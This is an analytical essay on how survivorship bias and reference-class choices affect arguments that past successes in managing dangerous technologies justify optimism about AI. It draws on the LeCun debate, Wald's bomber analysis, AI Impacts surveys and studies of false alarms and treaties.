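# Survivorship bias in citing past technological successes as grounds for optimism about AI

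## The argument from past successes and the objection to it

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group from the members that passed a filter, when the filter depends on how they turned out. For example, the average return of investment funds still trading today overstates how well funds do, because it leaves out funds that lost their clients' money and closed. People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to turn out well often point out that earlier technologies also frightened people, and the world came through. They note that the ozone layer is recovering, computers kept running on 1 January 2000, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Critics answer that these cases come to mind because they ended well, so they are poor evidence of how such cases end in general.

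Both sides rely on the idea that past cases of the same kind can help predict how a new case will go. Statisticians call that set of cases a reference class, and the share of it that had a given outcome the base rate. If 30 of 100 similar bridges needed major repairs within ten years, 30% is a sensible first guess for the chance that the next bridge will too, before an engineer has looked at it. For dangerous technologies, the outcome of interest is successful management, and the two sides disagree about which cases belong in the class and whether anyone has counted all of them.

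### False alarms and handled dangers

Optimists use history to make two arguments that are easy to confuse. The false-alarm argument is that warnings about earlier technologies were wrong, so warnings about AI are probably wrong too. The track-record argument is that the earlier dangers were real but people got them under control, so people can do the same with AI.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a well-known version of the false-alarm argument at a public debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) lists Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio of the Montreal institute Mila as speaking for the motion, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute against it. LeCun recalled that Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, that the Catholic Church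 opposed the printing press, and that people once believed train passengers could not breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. Bengio argued that AI was unprecedented because it could design and produce improved copies of itself. LeCun replied that people had made the same argument about computers fifty years earlier.

Mitchell made a similar argument about forecasts, that because people in the 1960s were wrong to think machines with general, human-like intelligence were close, people who think so now are wrong too. This summary comes from an opponent's account of the debate, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?*, and she might put the argument more carefully.

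Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had made the same argument two weeks earlier. Andreessen (2023) wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* that every new technology that matters has set off a moral panic, and he named electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. As evidence he cited the Pessimists Archive, a website of old newspaper clippings about the menace of new inventions, which LeCun also cited on stage. Andreessen conceded that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes and that a panic can form around a legitimate concern. His case against the risk of human extinction rests mostly on a separate claim, that AI is mathematics and code and so has no goals of its own.

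The psychologist Steven Pinker uses both arguments in a single newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He divides threats into figments of cultural pessimism and genuine problems that people can solve. He counts extinction by AI as a figment and compares it to the Year 2000 bug, a date-handling fault that was expected to bring down the world's computers but, in his account, would hardly have done so. He counts climate change and nuclear war as genuine problems, and to show that they can be solved he mentions that the world has already dealt with atmospheric nuclear testing and the ozone hole. He therefore uses the ozone hole as a reason for hope about the climate, not about AI, since he doesn't think extinction by AI is a problem that needs solving.

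Other people do apply the track record to AI. In TIME magazine in September 2026, Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, made it their main claim that people have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*). A month earlier, Thomas Greminger, who runs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, had offered ozone, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation as precedents (Greminger, 2026, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*). At a Security Council session on AI, one speaker pointed to nuclear arms control and aviation safety as challenges the international community had met (UN News, 2025). LeCun himself, in an interview recorded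 before the Toronto debate, likened making AI safe to making turbojets safe (The Hub, 2023). Unsafe turbojets kill people, so his comparison is an argument about handling a real danger.

The two arguments conflict. If the warnings about AI are a panic, it is sensible to ignore them, but the track record consists largely of cases in which people heeded warnings. Chemists warned that certain industrial gases would destroy ozone, they were right, and governments restricted the gases. Each success of this kind is evidence against the false-alarm argument because it involved a warning that proved correct.

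Let *w* be the share of warnings that point to a real danger, and *s* the share of real dangers that people manage. The chance that a warned-of danger is real and goes unmanaged is then *w*(1 − *s*). If *w* is 50% and *s* is 40%, for instance, that chance is 30%. LeCun's example of trains is evidence that *w* is low, and the ozone treaty is evidence that *s* is high. The Year 2000 bug can be evidence for a low *w* if the danger was imaginary, or for a high *s* if programmers averted it, but an optimist who uses it for both counts it twice.

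### Wald's aircraft

The standard example of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. In the popular telling, American officers saw that the bullet holes in bombers returning from raids clustered on the wings and fuselage, and proposed to put extra armour there. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in a statistical research group at Columbia University, told them to armour the places with few holes, such as the engines. Enemy fire presumably struck all parts of the planes, but the bombers hit in the engines were missing from the sample because they had crashed.

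Wald's 1943 memoranda contain equations and not this scene, but they do contain the reasoning. In one worked example, 400 planes fly out and 380 return. Of those, 320 are untouched and 60 have between one and five hits. Someone inspecting the returned planes would see 60 damaged aircraft and none that a hit had brought down. Wald assumes that enemy fire brought down all 20 missing planes, which means it hit 80 planes in total and destroyed a quarter of them. Assuming also that every hit is equally dangerous, he calculates that a plane has about an 85% chance of surviving any one hit. He can do this because he knows how many planes took off.

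Critics of LeCun and Andreessen say that their examples show survivorship bias, because fire, writing, printing, trains and computers were all chosen from technologies about which the worst fears did not come true. By contrast, people who thought that hydrogen airships were too dangerous for mass transport were right, and so were people who suspected that certain food additives caused cancer or that certain pesticides poisoned more than pests. A list of overblown scares leaves these cases out by definition. A guest essay in Daily Maverick calls the alarms in the Pessimists Archive "amusing in hindsight", but they were also selected with hindsight. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, asked in the margin whether anyone had ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology and, if so, where those people were in the archive.

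The false-alarm argument has two premises, that people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies and that AI is a new technology. The conclusion is that people are probably overestimating the risks of AI. But the examples support only a narrower first premise, that people usually overestimate the risks of technologies *that turned out to be safe*, which is true almost by definition. Applying this premise to AI requires assuming that AI will turn out to be safe, which is what had to be proved.

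The broad premise is hard to defend by saying that most technologies are harmless from the start, given the existence of safety regulators and the early record of most machines. A better defence is that engineers make technologies safe by trial and error. Engines caught fire many times before designers learned to fit firewalls and extinguishers, so their safety today comes from fixing a long run of failures, not from lucky survival. I think that is right about engines, and it is probably what LeCun had in mind with his turbojets. But this defence replaces the false-alarm argument with the track-record argument, because it implies that the early fears about engines were sensible. It also covers only technologies whose early failures leave someone able to try again.

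### The arithmetic of selective citing

The same bias can creep into the track record, and a short formula gives its size. Take a class of *N* real dangers, of which people managed a share *s*. Suppose that any given failure has some small chance *c* of coming up in an argument, and that any given success is *k* times as likely to come up, so its chance is *kc*. On average the argument will then contain *kcsN* successes and *c*(1 − *s*)*N* failures. Divide the successes by the total, and *c* and *N* cancel:

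cited share of successes = *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

With *s* at 40% and *k* at 4, this is 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.6), or 73%. People failed to manage most of the dangers in this imaginary class, yet a listener would hear nearly three successes for every failure. Both inputs are illustrative. Other values give the following:

| True share managed (*s*) | Cited share, *k* = 1 | Cited share, *k* = 4 | Cited share, *k* = 10 |
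|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 31% | 53% |
| 40% | 40% | 73% | 87% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 98% |

In the example, the true odds of success are 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. Selective citing multiplies these odds by *k*, which is 4 here, so a listener hears odds of 8 to 3. Dividing those odds by *k* would undo the bias, but the listener doesn't know *k*. If *k* is 1, the true share of successes is 73%; if *k* is 10, it is 21%.

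Speeches and opinion essays are a more extreme case because they often cite no failures. As *k* grows without limit, the cited share approaches 100% for any *s* above zero. A speaker who mentions only successes, and has half a dozen to cite, would give the same speech whether people manage 20% of dangers or 90%, so the speech gives no reason to prefer one figure to the other.

All of this can happen without dishonesty. Successes leave behind treaties, agencies and anniversaries, and the people responsible are happy to talk about them. Organisations have reasons to keep quiet about failures. A failure bad enough to kill everyone would leave nobody to cite it, an effect known as observer selection. *k* can also be below 1. Someone who cites only disasters has a *k* close to zero, and the formula then understates success just as badly.

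### What the objection leaves standing

Showing that a sample is biased does not show that the opposite conclusion is true. In Wald's example, the returned planes give a badly misleading picture of how dangerous a hit is, yet 95% of the planes came home. The list of successes could likewise be a biased selection from a history that went mostly well. Anyone who cites airships and pesticides in reply to LeCun and concludes that AI will probably be a disaster makes the same mistake he did. The objection removes one reason for confidence, but the others, including Andreessen's claim that code has no goals and Pinker's that intelligence does not bring a will to dominate, must be judged separately.

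The objection also has no force against a modest version of the track-record argument, which claims only that states *can* cooperate against a technological danger. One example, such as the ozone treaty, is enough to show that, however it was chosen. Robinson and Üzümcü's headline claim is of this kind, as is Pinker's remark that meeting the challenges of climate change and nuclear war is by no means utopian. Survivorship bias becomes a problem when someone infers from past successes that we will probably succeed again. That inference depends on a success rate, which cannot be estimated without counting the failures too.

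Wald could calculate his rate because someone had recorded how many planes took off. Nobody kept a similar record of dangerous technologies when they were first developed, so anyone estimating *s* must first decide which technologies to count.

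## Deciding which risks count

In *Can we know what to do about AI?*, posted on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, JonahS (2013) listed people who had predicted something at least ten years ahead and acted on the prediction, to find out whether anyone could usefully prepare for advanced AI that early. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, replied that many of the cases were famous because the prediction had come true or had mattered, so the ratio of successes to failures in the list was "almost meaningless". JonahS thought that was too strong and asked how large a selection effect Shulman was assuming. This was in effect asking for the value of *k* in the formula for selective citing, which nobody can work out from a list of cases that people happened to remember.

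The remedy for survivorship bias is to define which risks count, collect every case that fits the definition, and only then look up how each one ended. For arguments about AI, the relevant class is hard technological risks, meaning large dangers that technology creates and that people can reduce only by acting against strong incentives or by many parties acting together. Applying this definition still requires several decisions, each of which can change the answer.

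### Seven choices

The definition leaves out natural hazards such as asteroids, since the question is how well people cope with things they have made and often don't want to give up. Mixing the two kinds can also distort a rate. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected rates from many kinds of past event to estimate the chance that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. One of his classes put bioterrorism together with asteroids, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, and no estimate in it was higher than 0.056% over fifty years. He noted that people may only ever find themselves in worlds where natural risks are low, which would make asteroids a poor guide to dangers of human origin. But excluding natural hazards also excludes one of the optimists' best examples, the eradication of smallpox, which is a natural disease. Some hazards are partly natural. Bacteria evolve resistance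 to antibiotics without help, but antimicrobial resistance still counts because people speed it up by using the drugs.

Requiring a danger to threaten more harm before it counts makes the sample more relevant to AI but also smaller. A low threshold gives a large sample, but it includes dangers such as faulty toasters that nobody would compare to nuclear war. If a danger must be able to kill millions, airliner accidents are excluded, because even the worst crash kills hundreds. If it must be able to end humanity, the sample cannot include any recorded failures, because nobody would have survived to record one.

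Requiring a warning is reasonable, because nobody can manage a danger that nobody has noticed. But requiring a warning before *any* harm is stricter than requiring one before *most* of it, and the result can depend on whose warning counts. American doctors objected to leaded petrol in the 1920s, soon after it went on sale and before nearly all the harm. The geochemist Clair Patterson published his evidence of widespread lead pollution in the 1960s, after about forty years of harm. A rule that requires an early warning would include leaded petrol if the doctors' objections count, but exclude it if only Patterson's evidence does.

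Another possible rule is to count a risk only if someone profited from continuing the risky activity, which excludes problems that everybody wanted solved. Airliner accidents are doubtful by this rule, since airlines lose money and customers when planes crash. The Year 2000 bug is also doubtful, because although companies saved money by putting off repairs, none gained from computer failures. Incentives can also change in the middle of a case. Maxwell (1997) argues that the chemical company DuPont, the dominant producer of ozone-destroying gases, influenced policy on them by pursuing its own economic interests. Someone who looks only at DuPont's interests when the ozone treaty was signed might conclude that there was little resistance to overcome, so the rule should use the incentives that existed at the time of the warning.

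The number of parties who must act matters because any of them can refuse. MIT Technology Review reported the scholar Rowlands's view that an environmental agreement needs every key actor, including developing countries, to see it as being in their interest. That was true for ozone-destroying gases, but the magazine judged it harder to achieve for climate change. A technological risk counts as hard here if it involves either strong incentives or many parties. If the definition required both, leaded petrol, asbestos and tobacco would no longer count, because a single government can ban or tax them at home without waiting for others. People acted late in all three cases, so excluding them would make the record look better.

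The choice of start and end dates affects which risks are included. Starting in 1945 leaves out the early warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol. If the period starts centuries earlier, researchers must rely on thin records and, far enough back, decide whether to include collapsed societies. At the recent end, a danger first noticed five years ago has had little time to cause harm or come under control. But excluding every ongoing danger would remove nuclear war and climate change and leave mostly resolved problems.

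Any tally of past risks also depends on what counts as one case. Nuclear fission is one technology but brings several hazards, including war, the spread of weapons to new countries and reactor accidents. Well over a hundred countries have stopped selling leaded petrol for cars, so counting by country would turn one hazard into that many successes. Counting treaties leaves out every danger on which governments never signed an agreement, so it selects cases that had already gone partly right.

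Freitas-Groff's figures show how much an estimate of risk can depend on what counts as one case. He asked how likely a threatening new invention is to cause human extinction, given that no earlier one has. His method amounts to adding one imaginary case to the record and counting it as half an extinction, so after *n* inventions and no extinctions, the estimate is 0.5 / (*n* + 1). His results run from 0.61% when he counts single inventions to 6.33% when he counts broad categories of them, a tenfold difference from the same history. Those figures imply about 81 inventions or about seven categories.

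### Judging difficulty at the time of the warning

The word "hard" in the definition can lead people to wrongly exclude solved problems. Once people have solved a problem, it looks easy because everyone can see the solution and how much work it took, so they may conclude that it was never hard.

Critics often say the ozone problem was easy to solve. But Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the ozone treaty, told a US Senate committee that few gamblers would have bet on the treaty when the talks began (Benedick 2005). Four years earlier, he had written that even during the negotiations of 1986 and 1987, few observers believed governments could agree on strong controls. He was looking back and had reason to be proud of the result, so forecasts and company statements from 1986 would be better evidence. But if he is right, ozone belongs among the dangers that looked hard to solve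 at the time, even if the solution turned out to be cheap.

How hard a danger looked at the time matters because the reference class will be applied to a new danger, and nobody knows in advance whether a new danger will be easy to fix. Suppose ten dangers looked hard when the warnings came, and people managed four of them, a rate of 40%. If a later writer decides that two of the four were easy after all, the class shrinks to eight dangers with two successes, or 25%. The formula for selective citing gives the same rate when *k* is one half. If the writer relabels all four, the rate falls to zero by definition, because every danger that people managed now counts as easy.

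Failures can mislead in the same way, because when nobody has controlled a danger, it is easy to assume that nobody could have and to forget the cheap remedies that people turned down. So an analyst should judge the difficulty of every case by how people saw it when the warning came, including what the remedy seemed likely to cost, who opposed it and how many had to agree.

### The reference class problem

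Philosophers call the general difficulty the reference class problem. Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a particular man of fifty is to live to eighty. The man smokes and runs marathons, and both his parents lived past ninety. Each fact puts him in a class with a different survival rate, and nothing marks one class as the right one. The insurer could use only people who share all three traits, but there would be too few of them to give a reliable rate. If the insurer keeps adding traits, the class eventually contains only the man himself, and it gives no survival rate because no one yet knows whether he will reach eighty.

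Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that this problem affects versions of all the main theories of probability, including the theory that probabilities are degrees of belief. Many philosophers used to treat it as a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency within a class. Hájek thought the versions that escape it leave unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions. He splits the problem in two. The first part, the question of what the man's true probability is, disappears if every probability is conditional. The man then has one chance given that he smokes and another given that he runs marathons, and no chance apart from any such condition. The second part is how the insurer should decide which of these to act on, and Hájek concedes that this remains unsolved.

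The same goes for dangerous technologies. Any base rate of successful management depends on the criteria used to calculate it, so anyone who quotes a rate should also state the criteria.

People arguing about AI often skip the step of deciding which risks count. Forecasters distinguish the inside view, which works from the details of a case, from the outside view, which uses the record of similar cases instead. The outside view does well on everyday questions. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* (2021) cites a study of Japanese students who, on average, expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked when they had usually finished similar tasks, they said one day before the deadline, which was correct for the essays too.

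Robin Hanson, an economist, argues that forecasts of the distant future should also start from a class of similar past cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that this leads to "reference class tennis", in which one person compares the internet to the invention of agriculture and another compares it to television. Each thinks their own class is the obvious one, and neither can persuade the other. He thinks the outside view works for essays because essays are much alike, whereas the internet and agriculture have little in common. Appealing to similarity doesn't settle which class to use, because people need some idea of what counts as similar before they can choose one, as Manheim (2020) noted in *Multitudinous outside views*.

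The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped develop the idea of the outside view, advised looking at several reference classes. If they roughly agree, the answer is probably about right, and if they don't, "you need to do some more thinking" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting*, 2023).

Freitas-Groff did use several reference classes, and his estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted them. He thinks the tennis objection is informative but not very damaging, because some classes are more plausible than others and because the exercise shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. In his estimates, the risk rises with the weight given to what humans did to other animals. That seems a fair defence. The exercise doesn't settle the argument,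 but it shifts the focus from the number to whether AI is more like a new species or a new machine.

### AI Impacts' search for early action

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, set its criteria first and then looked for cases. The criteria came from a suggestion that work on AI safety has several features that successful past efforts rarely share. If so, either people have tried such efforts and failed, which would be a reason for pessimism, or hardly anyone has tried, which would not.

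AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) looked for efforts that met six conditions. The danger had to be unlike earlier problems, leading scientists had to be largely unconcerned, and the prediction had to be complicated. The remedy had to have little other use, and the people working on it had to get little feedback, so that they had one shot at success. Work had to begin at least fifteen years before the expected event.

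AI Impacts found four examples that fitted its criteria reasonably well. Three were the work of Leó Szilárd, a physicist who patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and got the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret in 1936. He then pressed other physicists to withhold findings that might help Germany, and in 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to warn that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fourth was *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells about nuclear weapons, though AI Impacts wasn't sure that Wells meant it as a warning. AI Impacts rightly asked how well each effort fitted before asking whether it had worked, but all four concerned the same hazard, and nobody can calculate a success rate from one hazard.

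Four years later, AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) tried again with 20 new leads. One researcher spent about half an hour on each, scored it from 0 to 10 on similar criteria plus severity, and took a weighted average. Years in advance counted for 20 of the 44 points of weight, lack of feedback for 10 and severity of the threat for only 2. The survey found no clear example of prescient action, but six cases that deserved a closer look. Szilárd's efforts, the benchmark, scored 7.24, and none of the new leads scored higher.

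Several of these cases also come up in arguments about the track record, and applying the criteria to them gives surprising results. Patterson's campaign against leaded petrol scored 3.74, near the bottom, because he was responding to an existing problem. But leaded petrol clearly fits the definition of a hard technological risk, since it was a large danger and companies made money from it. It becomes a central case if the criterion is that someone had to act against strong incentives, rather than that someone acted long before the harm.

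The Year 2000 bug scored 5.76, and AI Impacts called it easy to address even if no one acted until shortly before the event. AI Impacts made that judgement twenty years afterwards, when hindsight can make a solved problem look easy, and programmers in 1995 may have seen it differently.

Antibiotic resistance scored highest of the new leads, at 7.11. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that people who took too little of it could make microbes resistant. AI Impacts said this warning came more than 20 years before the first documented resistant bacteria, but researchers had reported penicillin-resistant staphylococci, a common cause of infection, in 1942. If Fleming was describing something that had already begun, the case loses points on the most heavily weighted criterion.

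The ranking was not meant to be exact. On average, the high estimate for each case was 80% above the low one, and more than half the cases had a high estimate above Szilárd's score. The leads came from internet searches, friends and colleagues, and a bounty for suggestions, so efforts that everyone has forgotten had little chance of being included.

The clearest finding was that even people preparing for rare events had usually been able to learn from feedback as they went. Those preparing for Hurricane Katrina, for example, could learn from earlier hurricanes. AI Impacts offered two explanations: either feedback is usually more plentiful than people expect, which would be good news for AI, or AI is unusual in offering so little. The survey doesn't establish which is right. The absence of clear examples isn't a record of failure either, because a class with no clear members has no success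 rate. Almost no cases meet criteria strict enough to pick out dangers much like AI, and loosening the criteria brings in cases that are less like it.

### Five grades and twelve cases

A rate also needs a rule for outcomes. "Managed" and "not managed" are too crude, because they put a danger that people averted in time together with one that they dealt with after it had killed millions. Five grades keep the main differences apart:

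- *Prevented*: people acted on the warning, and as a result the main harm never came.
- *Controlled late*: people brought the danger down, but only after it had done large harm that earlier action could have avoided.
- *Held so far*: the worst outcome has not happened but still could.
- *Not controlled*: the harm is under way, or has run its course, and people's efforts have not been enough to stop it.
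- *Danger disputed*: informed people still disagree about whether the danger was real or serious, so nobody can be sure whether the outcome was a rescue or a false alarm.

A risk that was "controlled late" counts as a success if the question is whether people eventually cope with dangerous technologies, but not if the new danger might leave no second chance.

The twelve cases used here are an illustrative class, chosen because people argue about them. They are not a random sample or a complete list.

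| Case | What made it hard | What people argue about |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | Companies sold the gases, and many countries had to agree | Whether it was a hard problem or a lucky, easy one |
| Leaded petrol | Fuel and additive companies profited | Whether action after decades of poisoning is a success |
| Asbestos | Mining and building firms profited | Whether bans in some countries are enough |
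| Tobacco | Cigarette companies profited, and smokers were addicted | Whether a fall in smoking counts while millions still die |
| Laboratory escapes | Many laboratories in many countries must be careful | How many escapes nobody has reported |
| Nuclear war | Rival states rely on the threat of it | Whether the peace since 1945 owes more to skill or luck |
| Year 2000 bug | Countless organisations had to repair software by a fixed date | Whether the danger was ever serious |
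| Nuclear proliferation | A state can gain power by building the bomb | Whether slow spread is a success |
| Climate change | Fossil fuels are profitable, and all large emitters must act | Whether partial progress counts for anything yet |
| Antimicrobial resistance | Each patient and farmer gains from using the drugs | Whether new drugs can keep up with resistance |
| Airliner accidents | Manufacturers, airlines and regulators must cooperate across borders | Whether it belongs, since airlines want safe aircraft |
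| Recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms) | Scientists had to restrain research they wanted to do | Whether the early fears had any basis |

A stricter analyst would drop airliner accidents and perhaps the Year 2000 bug, but this report includes both because optimists rely on them. Nuclear weapons appear twice, as war and as proliferation, because a country can give up its weapons programme without making war between existing nuclear powers less likely. Someone who counts technologies instead of hazards would merge the two nuclear entries and have eleven cases.

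With only twelve cases, each choice about which to include can change the rate substantially. If four of them had ended well, the rate would be 33%, and removing one of those four would lower it to 27%. Because the twelve come from arguments, selective citing may also have shaped the set. Avoiding that would take a sampling list, drawn up without regard to how the cases ended.

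## Existing lists of warnings, treaties and abandoned technologies

Nobody seems to have drawn up a list of hard technological risks to sample from. The closest substitutes are lists that researchers made for other purposes, which cover public alarms, regulations that someone called needless, treaties, and technologies that people dropped or never built. A list of alarms can help estimate *w*, the share of warnings that point to a real danger. Estimating *s*, the share of real dangers that people manage, also requires a record of whether action worked, and only the treaty researchers tried to measure that.

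### Public alarms from 1948 to 1971

In 1977 Edward Lawless published a catalogue of technologies that had caused public controversy between 1948 and 1971. He included cases because people had argued about them, whichever side was right. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University later re-examined 31 of the cases. He chose old alarms because scientists had had about thirty years to find out which were justified. According to a review of his 2004 book *True Warnings and False Alarms* in *Resources*, the magazine of the institute that published the book, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not.

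That puts *w* at 58% for this list. If the 31 cases were a random draw from a larger pool of alarms, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 74%. Even so, the figure counts against the false-alarm argument. LeCun and Andreessen took their examples from scares that look silly today, whereas Lawless took his from controversies in general, and Mazur thought that more than half of them concerned a real threat to health. But four in ten were false alarms, and a real threat could still be small.

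Mazur expected critics to object to his verdicts. Experts still disagree about many of these hazards, opponents of a technology tend to rate its risks higher than its supporters do, and some critics would say that choosing between the two sides is political rather than scientific. That is a fair worry about any single case, but it matters less for the total unless his mistakes mostly run in one direction.

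He also looked for signs that newspaper readers at the time could have used to decide which warnings to believe. The best sign was the source, as warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were right more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen groups. Isolated warnings were also right more often than those that appeared when the news was already full of other health threats. Warnings that journalists or campaigners had hyped were as likely to be valid as the rest.

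These patterns come from small groups, and Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring* is a famous exception. Carson had some scientific training but was a writer, not a researcher at an institution. Her warning wasn't isolated either, since her readers remembered a false alarm over cranberries treated with weedkiller and a true one over thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects. Anyone applying Mazur's signs would have doubted her, but DDT did harm wildlife.

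Lawless could include only dangers that somebody had publicly raised an alarm about, so his catalogue leaves out hazards that a company or laboratory kept secret and hazards that nobody noticed until it was too late. These gaps don't affect *w*, which is a share of warnings, but they would matter for estimating *s* from the list. Many of the alarms were about things like food additives, which a single regulator could deal with, so they don't meet the definition of a hard technological risk.

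Mazur's verdicts don't cover what people did about the 18 real dangers. Someone could assign each of them one of the five grades, and the resulting success rate would at least come from a list that nobody had chosen for how its cases turned out.

### Claims of needless regulation

Critics of regulation often complain that governments act on dangers that turn out to be imaginary. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner checked how many of these complaints were justified. They searched for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed people in industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases in which someone had called government action needless. Most of the cases came from a few works, including Mazur's book.

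Hansen and Tickner accepted a case as a false alarm only if it passed two tests. First, a government authority had to have acted against the suspected risk, for example with a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label. Second, later evidence had to give at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. This phrase comes from a climate science scale, where it means 67% to 95% confidence. Hansen and Tickner relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then on reviews by national agencies, and otherwise on journal articles. Only four cases passed both tests.

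| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm that led to regulation | 4 | Saccharin |

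Two of the four accepted cases involved natural diseases, not technology. In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and in 1971 farm officials had extra maize planted because they wrongly expected a crop disease to destroy much of the harvest. The other two were warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, and American officials' reluctance to let food producers kill germs with radiation.

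Hansen and Tickner's four out of 88 is under 5%, while Mazur found 13 false alarms out of 31, or 42%. The two results are compatible because a false alarm in Mazur's sense can fail both of Hansen and Tickner's tests. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false, but health agencies went on recommending the vaccine, so there was no needless regulation to count. Mazur counted the cranberry scare as a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner left it undecided because the evidence didn't give them high confidence that the weedkiller was harmless.

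Seven of the 88 cases came from Mazur, and Hansen and Tickner rejected all seven. They rejected five because of how they had defined a false alarm. They said the danger was real only for the other two, mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate, so for those two the disagreement is about the facts.

Counting their cases more as Mazur did brings the results closer together. If we assume that all 11 alarms that led to no regulation were false, and leave out the unsettled and mixed cases, 28 of the remaining 43 alarms (65%) were real. This is only a rough check, since the cases were on the list because critics thought they were false.

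Hansen and Tickner also made it harder to class a risk as false than as real. They required evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it before calling a risk real, but the harm could be limited. Acid rain qualified because it had damaged some sensitive forests, mainly spruce and fir high in the mountains of the eastern United States. A false risk required near agreement among scientists that it didn't exist, which is hard to get. They noted that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Some of the 32 unsettled cases are therefore probably false alarms that nobody can yet show to be false.

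They admitted that sorting the cases involved some subjective judgement and that other researchers might get a different total. L. A. Cox's "Regulatory False Positives: True, False, or Uncertain?" discussed the problem in *Risk Analysis* in 2007, and Hansen and two co-authors published a response. The narrower finding, that most of the complaints they collected don't hold up as made, seems safe. The worries dismissed as needless included ozone depletion, global warming and lung cancer from second-hand smoke.

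### Lists that depend on the ending

Hansen and Tickner went further and concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings. But they had no count of ignored warnings. The first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2001, contained only cases in which people had been warned and had taken no preventive action. While preparing it, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner wrote their chapter for the second volume to fill that gap.

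Using the 2001 volume to judge how people usually respond to warnings would be like judging the danger of bombing raids from the wrecks alone. Readers can learn from it how officials and companies come to ignore evidence, but not how often they do.

AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) has the opposite bias. It lists events that activists cited as evidence of a technology's danger and that led to lasting policies, so most of its dozen entries, including the Chernobyl reactor disaster and the discovery of the ozone hole, led to new rules. One exception is the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, which prompted some efforts to ban risky virus research but no significant change in policy. The size of the response often had little to do with the harm. The cloning of Dolly the sheep hurt nobody, but AI Impacts includes it among the events that led European countries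 to ban genetically modified crops.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, collected cases of restraint in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal blog Verfassungsblog, to answer people who think that nobody can hold back a powerful technology. The American, British and Soviet governments all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Engineers never built the physicist Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb, which would have been some 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The United States put half a billion copper needles into orbit to protect its radio communications, but then abandoned the project. Maas also included long delays, such as the centuries in which English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

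Maas thinks that survivorship bias makes people too gloomy about restraint. People know far more about the weapons that states built than about the ones they gave up, and some abandoned projects may have left no public record. In the formula for selective citing, he is saying that *k* is below 1 for restraint, so people hear about too few successes. That seems right for weapons, because governments often keep weapons research secret and a cancelled project has no victims or veterans to remember it.

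But Maas looked for cases of restraint, so his list can't show how often restraint succeeds. Calculating a rate would also require a list of the technologies that people tried and failed to stop. He gives a total for only one item, nuclear weapons programmes. He says that states started or considered 31 to 38 of them and abandoned most.

Maas concedes that some projects ended because of cost, bureaucratic infighting or doubts that the technology would work, and only a few because people feared the consequences. Only those few are evidence that people can manage a danger. Some of his explanations are also doubtful. He says that early electric cars lost out because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but weak batteries are at least as good an explanation.

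He doesn't claim that his list shows restraint would be easy for AI. Some of the projects governments gave up would have taken a long time to pay off and had no profitable uses along the way, and some had a single institution in charge. He thinks AI has these features to a lesser degree or not at all.

### Whether treaties work

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues studied whether treaties had worked, whereas Mazur and Hansen and Tickner studied whether dangers had been real. Steven Hoffman, a global health lawyer at York University in Toronto, led the project for ten years and describes it in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. His team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. They could combine the results of the 82 better studies, which covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties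 in existence.

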